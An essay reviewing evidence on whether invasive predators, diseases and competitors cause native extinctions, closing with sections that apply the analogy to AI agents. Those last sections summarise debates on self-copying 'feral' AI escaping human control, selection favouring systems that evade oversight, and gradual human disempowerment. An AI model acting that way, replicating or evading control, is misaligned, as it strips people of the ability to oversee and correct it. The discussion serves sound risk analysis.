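The red imported fire ant (*Solenopsis invicta*) is common in pastures and along roadsides in the south-eastern United States. King and Tschinkel (2006) poured large volumes of hot water on fire ant colonies in a pasture. This reduced fire ants by 65 per cent, but the other ants did not increase. Biologists had long believed that the fire ant succeeded in such places by outcompeting native ants.

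That result fits the passenger model, though the ploughing and grazing might have kept native ants away whatever happened to the fire ants. *Fire ants and native ants, Part 2* (King and Tschinkel 2008) describes a later experiment in Florida's Apalachicola National Forest, in which the researchers varied the disturbance and the fire ants separately. They ploughed some plots, mowed others and left the rest alone. In each group, they added mature fire ant colonies to some plots, only soil to others and nothing to the rest. They repeated these nine combinations at five sites and monitored the native ants for three years.

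Ploughing by itself greatly reduced the number and variety of native ants. Fire ants reduced only some species, and the two together did more harm than either alone. Tschinkel and King (2008) reported in *Fire ants (Solenopsis invicta) and native ants, Part 1* that fire ants founded many new colonies in the ploughed plots but not in the others. Colonies that the researchers planted in undisturbed forest survived well for three years, but Tschinkel and King (2013) found that most such colonies had vanished after six years, probably because no new ones replaced those that died.

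Stuble, Chick and colleagues (2013), in *Fire ants are drivers of biodiversity loss*, drew a different conclusion from the 2008 results. Planted fire ants reduced the number of native ant species about as much as ploughing did. Between 2004 and 2006, the number fell from about 29 to 24 in undisturbed plots with planted fire ants, and from about 27 to 23 in ploughed plots without planted colonies.

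In *Fire ants are not drivers of biodiversity change* (2013), King and Tschinkel replied that they had caused this harm themselves by introducing hundreds of mature colonies to a habitat that fire ants seldom colonise. Fire ants along the forest's 1,600 kilometres of maintained roadside had been producing winged queens for almost 50 years. No part of that section of forest was more than four kilometres from a road, yet its undisturbed areas had very few fire ants.

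The experiment therefore shows that fire ants can suppress native ants in intact forest, but that they rarely have the opportunity to do so in this one. Stuble and colleagues note that fire ants have invaded undisturbed habitats elsewhere. King and Tschinkel agree and say fire ants may harm native ants there, but consider the evidence largely correlational.

Stuble and colleagues also suspect that fire ants had already thinned out native ants across the region, leaving few to recolonise the plots after the fire ants were removed. King and Tschinkel answer that surveys from before and after fire ants arrived show only minor changes in the ant species of Florida's upland habitats. This is good evidence that fire ants have not eliminated many species there, but a species can become much rarer without disappearing from a survey.

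### Invaders that need an opening

Bauer (2012), in *Invasive species*, describes an intermediate case, the "back-seat driver", which needs or benefits from a disturbance that harms native species and then causes further declines itself. Didham and colleagues had proposed a similar model of "interacting drivers", in which removing the invader brings back only some native species. On the ploughed plots in Florida, fire ants behaved like back-seat drivers, because ploughing let them in and the two together did more harm than ploughing alone.

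An introduced gecko in Hawaii is a clearer example of this kind of competitor. According to Didham and colleagues, experiments showed that it reduced a native gecko's numbers by eating the insects both needed, but only where the insects were clumped together, as they were after people altered the habitat. Competition directly caused the decline, and human disturbance made the competition severe enough to cause it.

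In *Testing effects of invasive fire ants and disturbance on ant communities*, Roeder, Resasco and colleagues (2021) report an experiment in a South Carolina pine forest. They disturbed the soil in some plots, poisoned fire ants in others, did both in a third group and left a fourth alone. After 15 months, the number of other ant species was no lower where they had only disturbed the soil. It was about 42 per cent lower where they had used poison, although the driver model, in which invaders cause the decline, predicts an increase.

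Roeder and colleagues favour the interacting-drivers model, partly because a few species became more common in the poisoned plots. But the poison may have killed other ants too, despite the team's efforts to keep it away from them, so the experiment is weak evidence for any of the models.

### Tests in the eight cases

The table gives the best test available for each of the eight cases. "Both" means the invader benefited from an earlier change and then did harm of its own.

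| Case | Test | Result | Invader's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats and cats on islands | Removal | Many surviving native species recovered | Driver |
| Cats and foxes in mainland Australia | Exclusion by fences | Released mammals did well inside and mostly failed outside | Driver, probably alongside other causes |
| Nile perch in Lake Victoria | Timing, and later heavy fishing of the perch | Cichlids collapsed as perch spread, and some recovered as perch declined | Driver, possibly both |
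| Introduced prey that sustain predators | Removal of pigs and eagles together | Island foxes recovered | Probably an indirect driver |
| Chytrid fungus | Timing | At one Brazilian site, the fungus appeared only in frogs collected after the decline | Probably driver |
| Avian malaria and chestnut blight | Experimental infection for malaria, timing for blight | Most honeycreepers died after one infected bite, and chestnuts died as blight spread | Driver |
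| Grey squirrels in Britain | Timing, and partial removal by people and martens | Reds declined as greys spread, and some recovered where greys declined | Driver, through competition and disease |
| Introduced plants | Removal from small plots | Many savanna plants benefited, but 36 of 79 species did not | Both, varying by species |

The predators and diseases are all drivers or probable drivers of decline, but the competitors vary. Grey squirrels are drivers, though much of their effect comes from a virus, and introduced plants sometimes harm natives and sometimes only take their place. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and only two concern competitors, so the proportions are weak evidence about invaders in general. The drivers' effects also differ widely, from the extinction of wrens on islands to the decline of red squirrels, which remain common in much of Europe.

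A list of mechanisms can omit a cause that tests have found. In *Typology of the ecological impacts of biological invasions*, Carneiro, Leroy and colleagues (2025) defined 19 types of impact with the help of 60 experts, partly to stop biologists from confusing how an invader acts with what it causes. Their example of a shrinking range is the replacement of red squirrels by greys, which they attribute to competition without mentioning squirrelpox. A reader who counted such examples would attribute to competition some of the decline caused by the virus.

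### Real differences and unequal tests

Some of the contrast in the table comes from differences in how the tests were done. When conservationists eradicate rats, they clear a whole island and can watch the native species for years. In the savanna experiment, MacDougall and Turkington removed grasses from small plots for three years, while introduced plants still grew around the plots. Conservationists may also monitor mainly the species they expect to recover, whereas MacDougall and Turkington chose a place where the cause of the decline was in doubt.

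Diseases are easier to test than competition because a researcher can infect a captive bird and see within weeks whether it dies. Competition, such as that between squirrels, usually works more slowly, and its effect may take several generations to appear. Field experiments that add an invader are also rare, partly because researchers cannot ethically release one in a place it has not reached, as *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems* notes.

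Larger experiments can produce clearer results for competitors. Rusty crayfish invaded Sparkling Lake, in the northern United States, in the early 1980s, and a native crayfish and native sunfish declined. *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* describes how researchers began trapping the invaders throughout the 64-hectare lake in 2001. Over eight years, catches of rusty crayfish fell by more than 95 per cent, and the native crayfish and sunfish gradually recovered. The invaders were still scarce nearly 15 years after the trapping stopped.

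This is strong evidence that rusty crayfish helped cause the decline, although managers also limited fishing for the fish that eat them. It is weaker evidence that they did so through competition, since they could also have harmed natives by attacking them or destroying their habitat. If researchers had cleared only a few square metres of the lake bed, more rusty crayfish would soon have moved in, and the researchers might have learned very little.

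The tests probably do not explain the whole contrast. Reintroducing native species while the invader is still present allows a rough comparison of predators and competitors. In Australia, mammals released among cats and foxes almost always failed to establish. In the savanna, some native seedlings survived under heavy cover of introduced grass. Surviving seedlings are not yet a lasting population, but the grass did not eliminate the natives as quickly as foxes killed bettongs.

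Bradley and colleagues found that invaders do more harm to natives below them in the food chain, which also suggests a real difference. But they related harm to the invader's abundance, so disturbance that favours invaders and hurts natives could have inflated their figures.

Gurevitch and Padilla doubted much of the evidence against invaders, but they thought that a few kinds might account for most of the extinction risk. They listed some widespread rats, feral pigs, several predatory snakes and a few pathogens, and possibly some plants, including annual Mediterranean grasses. They thought introduced plants were more likely to displace natives and change communities than to cause extinctions.

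Longer studies might show more harm from plants. In its account of a 2026 study of European vegetation, the German biodiversity research centre iDiv reports that widespread, adaptable species can displace rare specialists over the long term, even where local plots gain species. A three-year removal experiment can therefore identify plants that an invader is suppressing now, but will miss most of those the invader is eliminating over a century.

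## Why islands and lakes lose so many species

Cats and ship rats live on every inhabited continent, but most of the extinctions linked to them happened on islands. Island species live in small areas with nowhere to escape to. Many also breed slowly, nest on the ground, cannot fly or had never encountered such predators. A species often has several of these disadvantages, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

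### What makes island species vulnerable

A single invasion can reach every member of a species that lives only on one small island. Zhang and colleagues found that the most consistent predictors of whether an island vertebrate is extinct or threatened were a small range and a narrow choice of habitats. This could be partly circular, because the Red List can class a species as threatened for having a small range, so they repeated the analysis without the species listed for that reason. Small range still predicted risk in birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians, and so did narrow habitat, though less clearly in mammals.

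Some species have small ranges because people or their animals had already eliminated them elsewhere. *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene* (Matthews, Sayol and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Cuban crocodile, which lived on many Caribbean islands before people arrived and now lives only on Cuba. The wrens on Stephens Island were also the remnant of a species that had once been more widespread.

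Isolation also prevents recovery. On a continent, animals from the next valley can replace a population that dies out. Saddlebacks returned to Big South Cape only because people carried them there. *Extinctions and threats to avifaunas on oceanic islands* (Zimbler-DeLorenzo, Zinner and colleagues, 2015) found that islands farther from a mainland had lost more bird species.

Slow breeding should matter too, because in the earlier model of cats and birds, a bird population that breeds faster can survive more cats. The evidence for this on islands is mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that larger island birds, mammals and reptiles were at greater risk, and larger animals usually breed more slowly. But people also prefer to hunt large animals, which could help explain the greater risk. In *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, Erin McCreless and colleagues tested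 body weight for the species with known weights, and none of their best models included it.

The evidence on flightlessness is stronger. All 26 species of rail (the family that includes the weka and the pūkeko) that have died out since 1500 lived on islands, according to *Characterizing the spatio-temporal threats, conservation hotspots and conservation gaps*. At least 20 of them were flightless, and only one is known to have flown. In *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands*, Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby (2026) compared 426 bird species that died out before 1500 with 10,165 living ones. On islands, flightless species were much more likely to have died out. Flightless birds are easy prey for both human hunters and rats, so this does not show which of them was responsible. Birds that nest in trees are not necessarily safe either. Zhang and colleagues cite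 studies on Norfolk Island and the Japanese island of Minami-Daitō, where ship rats reached nests at any height if branches connected them to the surrounding vegetation.

Island animals may also fail to recognise an introduced predator, or may respond to it in the wrong way, which ecologists call naivety. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that mainland bandicoots, whose ancestors lived with dingoes, avoid dogs, but island bandicoots do not. It also cites a study of Pacific island skinks that reacted to the smell of Pacific rats, which had been there for thousands of years, but not to the smell of ship rats or cats. But *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* cites a study of skinks that avoided ship rats on an island with a similar history, so experience of one predator may sometimes prepare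 animals for another. Few islands were entirely free of predators, since Matthews and colleagues count at least 59 extinct birds of prey that lived only on islands. Naivety can also fade, and Galápagos iguanas now flee from farther away than they did before people introduced predators. One analysis of many experiments found that introduced predators harm their prey more than native predators do. In *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, Wallach and Lundgren object that this result depends on four Australian baiting studies with no data on the predators.

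These traits do not fully explain why islands lose more species than continents. Lemoine and colleagues found that large birds and scavengers were at greater risk in both places, and concluded that the causes of extinction were probably similar, although the rates were much higher on islands. Flightlessness explains part of the difference because it evolves more often on islands. Much of the rest probably comes from small ranges and isolation, which leave a species with few surviving populations elsewhere.

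### Predators and bird losses on 220 islands

*Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) compared bird losses on 220 islands. A bird species was more likely to have disappeared from an island where more species of predatory mammal had become established after European colonisation. The effect was larger for birds endemic to islands.

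Other changes often came with the predators. On Mauritius, people hunted dodos and cleared forest while they were also introducing predatory mammals, so the effects may be impossible to separate. *Introductions of wildlife as a cause of species extinctions* (Atkinson 1996) illustrates the same difficulty with several case histories. Zimbler-DeLorenzo and colleagues note that Didham and others attributed the losses on the 220 islands to habitat destruction.

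In 2008 Karels and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that traces chains of causes, such as a large island attracting more people, who then bring more predators. They found that an island's area and distance from the mainland predicted extinctions best, and that introduced predators had a secondary effect. Blackburn's team argued in *The biogeography of avian extinctions on oceanic islands revisited* that the new analysis did not provide the insights Karels and colleagues claimed.

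Zimbler-DeLorenzo's team, which included a researcher from the 2008 analysis, then added each island's present human population. Their path coefficients estimate how many standard deviations the number of extinctions changes when another factor rises by one standard deviation and the rest stay the same. The coefficient was 0.32 for human population and about 0.18 for the number of introduced predator species, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance.

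These results weaken the claim that predators mattered most, but they do not show that predators mattered little. Present population is a crude guide to how much forest people cleared centuries ago, and the number of predator species is a crude measure of predation because it ignores how many animals of each species live on an island. The eradications described earlier are better evidence that predators suppress island birds, because they change the number of predators without changing the island's location or human population.

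### Which invaders do most harm on which islands

McCreless and colleagues studied a wider range of animals. They used records of 1,257 highly threatened or extinct vertebrate species, which had 2,656 breeding populations on 1,024 islands. A quarter of these populations had died out since 1500. The team sorted about 160 kinds of introduced mammal into 12 groups and built a statistical model of which populations survived.

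Rats, cats, pigs, and a combined group of mongooses and mustelids (stoats, ferrets and their relatives) accounted for most of the pattern. Mongooses and mustelids were on only 11 per cent of the islands but had a strong effect on every kind of native vertebrate. Most native groups were at greater risk where rats and cats lived together than where rats lived alone. This counts against leaving cats on an island to control its rats, though studies of some individual islands have found that cats protect native species this way.

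In the model, goats, rabbits and mice were not major causes of vertebrate losses worldwide. Goats and rabbits mostly eat plants, so they would harm native animals mainly by taking their food or cover. Their weak effect fits the finding that competitors cause few extinctions. However, the model could not distinguish competition from predation or habitat damage, and some species, such as pigs, can harm native animals in all three ways.

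The model also predicted how many surviving populations would die out without further conservation work.

| Native group | Where introduced mammals add most to the risk | Surviving populations predicted to die out |
|---|---|---|
| Flying birds | Small islands | 67% |
| Flightless mammals | Small and dry islands | 44% |
| Amphibians | Wet islands | 43% |
| Bats | Islands of any size with pigs | 34% |
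| Reptiles | Dry islands | 21% |
| Flightless birds | Wet islands | 17% |

McCreless and colleagues suggest that rats reach very high densities on small islands, while large islands have more places to hide and more native animals that eat rats or compete with them. Dry islands may have less food, which would put native mammals and reptiles under more pressure from predators and competitors. Flightless birds and amphibians may depend more on wet habitats and so meet the invaders there. The team did not test any of these explanations.

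The total of 896 predicted losses is uncertain. The team chose a cut-off that correctly identified 80 per cent of the populations that had died out, but it also counted some surviving populations as lost. In the worst case for the model's accuracy, only 475 of the 896 would die out. Removing the four groups of mammals would prevent 669 losses if the total is 896, and 194 if it is 475.

The model's main weakness is that it relies on which species shared an island. Only about half of the losses had dates, so the team could not check whether the mammals arrived first. Like the review of cats by Medina and colleagues, the model also left out native species that are doing well.

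### Islands that have already lost their vulnerable species

An island that people settled long ago may have few recent extinctions because its most vulnerable species died out before anyone recorded them. Suppose two islands each began with 100 bird species, including 30 that could not survive rats. Rats reached the first island 2,000 years ago and the second in 1850. The Red List counts only extinctions since 1500, so it would show none on the first island and 30 on the second. The first island's birds would seem hardier, although both islands lost 30 species.

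Ecologists call this an extinction filter. Blackburn and colleagues found evidence of it on islands with more introduced predators, which had lost more bird species but had no higher share of their surviving species under threat. Zimbler-DeLorenzo and colleagues found that islands with more extinctions had fewer threatened species than expected (a coefficient of −0.19), as did islands settled earlier. However, they left out 38 islands with neither extinct nor threatened birds, which could create part of the negative relationship.

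Many early extinctions are missing from the record. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that one wave of bird extinctions peaked around 840 BCE, as people reached islands across the western Pacific, and that a larger one peaked around 1300 CE, when they reached Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. Matthews and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 750 island bird extinctions went unrecorded, about one and a half times the number known.

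The filter may explain why McCreless and colleagues predict fewer losses for flightless birds than for any other group. Rats and cats may have already wiped out the species they could easily eliminate, leaving tougher species or birds on islands that those predators never reached.

Surviving one kind of predator does not make a species safe from another. Guam's forest birds had lived alongside people since prehistoric times, but most did not survive the brown tree snake. New predators can now arrive quickly. In *Are Modern Biological Invasions an Unprecedented Form of Global Change?*, Ricciardi notes that 11 mammal species reached New Zealand naturally over tens of millions of years, while 35 introduced species became established there within the last thousand years.

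### Why range size helps against competitors

"If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives," Dov Sax told The New York Times (2008). A competitor usually wins only in some habitats, as grey squirrels do in broadleaved woods but not in all conifer forests. In the same article, the ecologist James Brown accepted that introduced species may push natives out of much of their range, but argued that natives survive in refuges where they are the better competitors. In Hawaii, 40 introduced freshwater fish species had become established, and all five native species were still present.

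Range size might matter more for competition than for predation. Suppose a native species lives in ten habitats, and a competitor has a 70 per cent chance of displacing it from each. If these chances are independent, the competitor has about a 3 per cent chance (0.7¹⁰) of displacing it from all ten. A predator with a 98 per cent chance of eliminating it from each habitat has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of eliminating it from all ten. If the native lives in only one habitat, the chances are 70 and 98 per cent, so the competitor is nearly as dangerous as the predator.

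A competitor that wins in one wood will probably win in a similar one, so real habitats are not independent and the competitor is more dangerous than the 3 per cent suggests. Some habitats also limit predators and diseases. Nile perch were scarce along Lake Victoria's rocky shores, and malaria was rare in Hawaii's cold mountain forests. Sax's remark is therefore true only where the predator can live throughout its prey's range.

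If range size alone explained why competitors have caused so few recorded extinctions, they should have eliminated many species on small islands, where natives have few refuges. But records of bird extinctions seldom list competition as a cause. Natives may also survive because they can coexist with competitors in the same habitat, or because displacement is slow, as it is among plants.

### Lakes, continents and island plants

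For fish, a lake is much like an island, because land surrounds it and few fish can arrive from elsewhere. Lake Victoria is one of the largest lakes in the world, but its size did not protect its cichlids, because Nile perch could swim through most of it. A fish confined to one river system is similarly isolated, since it cannot cross land to reach another.

Freshwater animals may also have less experience with unfamiliar predators than animals on land or in the sea. Cox and Lima, cited in *Using effect size benchmarks*, argue that species on land and in the sea have mixed many times as natural barriers disappeared, while lakes and rivers stayed more isolated. People have now removed much of that isolation. By Ricciardi's figures, a new fish species established itself in North America's Great Lakes about once every 60 years before human settlement, compared with about once every three to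 five years in modern times.

Australia is too large for small ranges to explain its losses. The burrowing bettong disappeared from all of its huge mainland range, where it had no large refuge from cats and foxes. Australia therefore fits Sax's remark better than the idea that only species with small ranges are vulnerable. Dry conditions may also have contributed. McCreless and colleagues found that introduced mammals do more harm to flightless mammals on dry islands, and Wallach and Lundgren note that Australia's extinctions were concentrated in its deserts, where cats and foxes can be more common.

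Zhang and colleagues found that birds, mammals and reptiles were more often extinct or threatened on islands than on continents, but found no significant difference for amphibians. They attribute the lack of difference partly to the chytrid fungus, pollution and climate change, which affect islands and continents alike. A large continental range gives a frog less protection if the fungus and its reservoir hosts are present throughout it.

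Island plants have small ranges and are as isolated as island birds, but few are known to have died out. Matthews and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 40,000 plant species that each live on a single island. If these had gone extinct at the same rate as island vertebrates, 3.1 per cent, about 1,240 would be gone. Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi counted only 153 extinct plants on islands and continents together. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because botanists have not assessed many island plants and have probably missed many extinctions. But it suggests that small ranges and isolation alone are not enough to drive a species extinct.

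Island plants may still be poorly prepared for some invaders. Matthews and colleagues list weaker defences against plant-eating animals among the traits that biologists think plants tend to evolve on islands. Goats may be far more dangerous to such plants than competing weeds are.

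## Whether AI agents that compete would threaten people less than AI agents that attack

Weeds have eliminated few species on record, while rats, cats and diseases have eliminated many. By analogy, an AI agent (a system that pursues goals by taking actions, with little step-by-step instruction) might seem less dangerous if it competed with people than if it attacked them. Most of the scientists who compare AI to introduced species still mean the comparison as a warning. Their critics reply that AI is closer to a farm animal than to an invader.

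### Predators, invaders and what Bengio's comparison assumes

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare AI to an invasive species in response to the hope that people and highly capable AI could strike a lasting bargain. They argue that bargains last when each side needs or fears the other. In their account, a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction because it needs the prey to survive. They think the invasive species is a better comparison for AI because predator and prey occupy different niches, while companies design AI to do what people do. A native species facing a much stronger competitor, they write, tends to end up "in a diminished role, if it survives at all".

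The claim that predators won't wipe out their prey because they need it for food holds only for predators with nothing else to eat. Cats that lived on rabbits helped to eliminate Macquarie Island's parakeets, and Nile perch lived on shrimps after most of the cichlids had gone. An AI that attacked people would have no reason to spare them unless it needed them for something.

Their claim about competitors fits the ecology better, since red squirrels and many savanna plants have declined without dying out. They support it with Harold Mooney and Elsa Cleland's 2001 review, *The evolutionary impact of invasive species*, which covers natives that invaders excluded or pushed into a different niche, as well as hybridisation, predation and extinction. The review supports the "diminished role" well, but it isn't evidence that competition alone often drives a species extinct.

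### Domesticated or feral

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) had already warned that AI systems able to copy themselves could spread uncontrollably and deplete the Earth's resources, as invasive organisms can. In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels developed the idea in PNAS. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that people and AI use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert some that people need to survive. Such a system would not have to be more intelligent than people, since even the very simple rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

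Müller and his two co-authors distinguish two ways in which AI could evolve. In a "breeder" scenario, people choose which systems to copy. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves and the ones that spread best become common, whether or not they are useful to anyone. The researchers doubt that breeding would keep AI safe. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it escape, whereas the traits farmers selected in animals did not help them escape. Imperfect control could also favour the systems that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The paper's abstract, excerpted in The Living Library, proposes restricting replication and treating variants of a model as genetic material.

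The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal, and at greater length in an essay. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that today's AI is domesticated. In one of the April paper's most advanced examples, coding agents rewrote themselves, but people set the tests that determined which agents were kept. Programmers have selected chess programs for skill for decades without making them harder to control. Selection by thousands of developers and users with different tastes is also more like the work of the many breeders who shaped dogs than like blind natural selection.

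Boudry and Simon Friederich had conceded in *The Selfish Machine* that AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI and accepts that feral systems would be very hard to remove. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of the essay, points out that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. But Boudry expects an endless contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not human extinction. He expects this partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey.

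This is much the same rule that Bengio and colleagues rely on, and it fails in the same cases because it describes species that have lived together for a long time. The chytrid fungus and the rosy wolfsnail were new to their victims, as feral AI would be to people. Boudry mentions one exception, the human hunters who eliminated several large Ice Age mammals, and answers that feral AI would also have to contend with benign AI. That is a better argument than the general rule because it identifies something that might stop feral AI, but it depends on the benign systems being at least as capable and remaining under human control.

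Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered in July that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems had already copied themselves in experiments, and that a possible collapse of society justifies acting before the evidence is complete. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that dog breeders knew nothing about genetics either, and that excessive caution also causes harm, such as the deaths from air pollution when countries burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeding and ecosystems but say regulators cannot use it unless they can measure when a system has become able to evolve.

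Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, and they differ mainly on how close it is. Resolving that disagreement would not show how much it would matter whether the AI competed or attacked.

### Do the reasons natives survive apply to people?

Introduced competitors have rarely, if ever, driven a species extinct by themselves. This suggests that people would probably lose ground to AI but survive, because AI has no use for people as food and would mostly compete with them for work, land and energy. Native species survive competitors mainly because the two have different needs, the natives have refuges and displacement is slow, so the comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the same would be true of people and AI.

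The needs of people and computers overlap less than those of any two meadow plants. People need food and computers need microchips, but both use electricity and land, and many data centres use fresh water for cooling. Even a small overlap can be fatal if the competitor is numerous enough. In the competition model used earlier for plants, a native persists only if αK₂ is less than K₁. Suppose the Earth could support ten billion people, and each AI system used a thousandth as much of what people need as a person does. If people did nothing to limit AI, five trillion systems would halve the number of people the Earth could support, and ten trillion would reduce it to zero.

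Those numbers are far larger than any that exist now, but software multiplies faster than people do. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.

Bengio and colleagues would say that AI and people overlap heavily in an area that matters, because companies build AI to do human jobs. But people may not lose a job for every one AI takes. Sax and Gaines found that a new species can enter an ecosystem without an old one dying out. Zimmer reported that ecologists had often thought this impossible once an ecosystem's fixed number of niches was full. Economies also create new kinds of work, though AI may learn to do that work too.

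Trade-offs also help competing species to coexist. Among the native ants in *Competitive Mechanisms Underlying the Displacement of Native Ants*, species that were good at exploiting food were poor at fighting for it, and vice versa. Argentine ants were good at both, largely because of their numbers, and displaced the natives. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* models invaders that have left their natural enemies behind and that people keep bringing in. Such invaders can eventually drive similar natives locally extinct, most probably when the environment is also changing. AI could resemble these invaders more than it resembles an ordinary weed, because one general-purpose system can do many unrelated kinds of work and companies keep supplying more copies.

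The second reason, that native species have refuges, applies less well to people. Native plants in California persist on poor soils, such as serpentine, where introduced grasses grow badly. But few places suit people and not machines, since computers need neither breathable air nor farmland. People's refuges would be mostly social, such as jobs in which customers want a human being, or laws that reserve land, income and decisions for people. Unlike serpentine soil, which stays poor in nutrients without anyone's help, these laws would last only as long as people could enforce them.

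A superior weed may need a century to replace a native plant, partly because plants grow and spread slowly. AI agents might displace people faster, since developers can copy an AI system in far less time than it takes to raise a child. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI could also pass on improvements acquired during use, which most organisms cannot do. If displacement still took decades, people, unlike plants, could use that time to respond. But if they noticed the change only after losing the means to reverse it, they could be left with something like an extinction debt.

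### The competitor that ploughs

People have driven many species extinct by taking over their habitat rather than attacking them. A farmer who ploughs a prairie to grow wheat takes light, water and soil from the native plants. This is resource competition, but Red List assessors record it as habitat loss. The evidence that competitors are fairly harmless therefore leaves out much of the harm done by people, the most destructive competitor.

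Bengio and colleagues make a related point by comparing AI to people, who are causing a mass extinction without intending to. An AI that covered farmland with power stations and computing centres would be more like a farmer than a weed. In the competition model, it would lower K₁, the number of people the land can support, and also use up part of the remaining capacity. In the earlier example, that combination eliminated a native plant that could have survived the competitor alone.

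People have also left room for other species, many of which live on farms and in cities. Governments have set aside reserves after noticing losses. Today's AI cannot plough land unless companies buy it and build the machines. But the objection makes the argument much less reassuring, because the argument relies on the record of squirrels and weeds, and an advanced AI would be able to rebuild its surroundings as people do.

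### Wages and the price of land

Most people pay for food and shelter by working, so AI could threaten their livelihoods without taking any food. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models workers whom AI can replace. In the model, while firms are switching to AI, these workers' pay equals the price of AI that can do the same job. For example, if AI can do an hour's work for five dollars, a firm that cares only about cost won't pay a person six dollars to do it.

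Other workers might gain. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) focuses on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap one input for another. If this elasticity is below one, AI and people complement each other, so more AI makes human work more valuable. If it is above one, pay for human work falls relative to pay for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) predicts that wages will rise at first, while AI complements workers, then stagnate or collapse as it replaces them.

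Wages also depend on what else is scarce. Suppose an economy's output is

√(R(H + A))

where R is a fixed supply of land and energy, H is hours of human work and A is hours of AI work of the same quality. Each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. The table shows what happens if AI adds three hours of work for every human hour, with each starting value set to 100.

| | Without AI | With AI |
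|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Pay for an hour of human work | 100 | 50 |
| Price of land and energy | 100 | 200 |
| Land and energy that an hour's pay can buy | 100 | 25 |

The economy produces twice as much, but a worker who owns nothing can afford only a quarter as much land and energy. Landowners gain. If the supply of land and energy also quadrupled, wages would not fall. In this example, a competitor for work threatens people by making a fixed resource more expensive.

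Low wages alone do not kill people, since children and pensioners mostly live without wages, supported by families, savings and governments. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that someone must receive the income from automation, that governments could direct part of it to people who lose their jobs, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Whether people survive very low wages would then depend on politics and on who owns the machines and the land.

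### Data centres and electricity bills in 2026

Electricity already offers a small test of competition between people and AI, because both use the same supply. PJM runs the largest electricity market in the United States, serving about 66 million people. It holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when needed. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports the market monitor's finding that data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions.

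Data centres' share is much smaller when other costs are included. Howland (2026) reports in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that total wholesale costs had risen 46 per cent to $56.7 billion in 2026 by late August, and that data centres accounted for 9 per cent of the total. Capacity is only one part of the wholesale bill, and the two figures cover different periods.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) instead blame the market's rules. In *Full of Cold Air*, they report that household bills in the region have risen by about 20 per cent, and attribute this mainly to how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. They estimate that errors in PJM's model will cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells energy data, including data on power orders for data centres.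 Both explanations could be partly right, because a badly designed auction can make extra demand more expensive than it needs to be.

This shows that AI can make a resource more expensive for people without anyone intending to harm them. It isn't an example of AI competing on its own behalf, because companies decided to build the data centres, not all of which run AI, and regulators decide who pays for the power.

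People have also resisted. *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026) describes proposals that include curtailing data centres' power. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that by November, consumer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from its demand forecast. They argued that going ahead could needlessly cost consumers billions of dollars.

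### Losing influence without dying out

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover or a hostile AI. Governments and companies depend on people as workers, customers, soldiers and voters, and so have reasons to look after them. If AI took over more of these roles, those reasons would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread between the economy, culture and politics. For example, a state that no longer needed its citizens' labour might give less weight to their votes, making it harder for them to protect their incomes.

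*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a form of disempowerment in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any realistic way to change how society is run. They would resemble a functionally extinct species, except that there would still be billions of them. The paper does not count ordinary delegation as disempowerment, since people who hand a task to AI can usually take it back.

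Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. The scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked strikes, laws and political movements. People's expectations of AI can change events before it arrives, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a solvent bank. Jedlička concludes that conflict over AI could slow, reverse or redirect its spread, and might itself cause some of the worst disruption.

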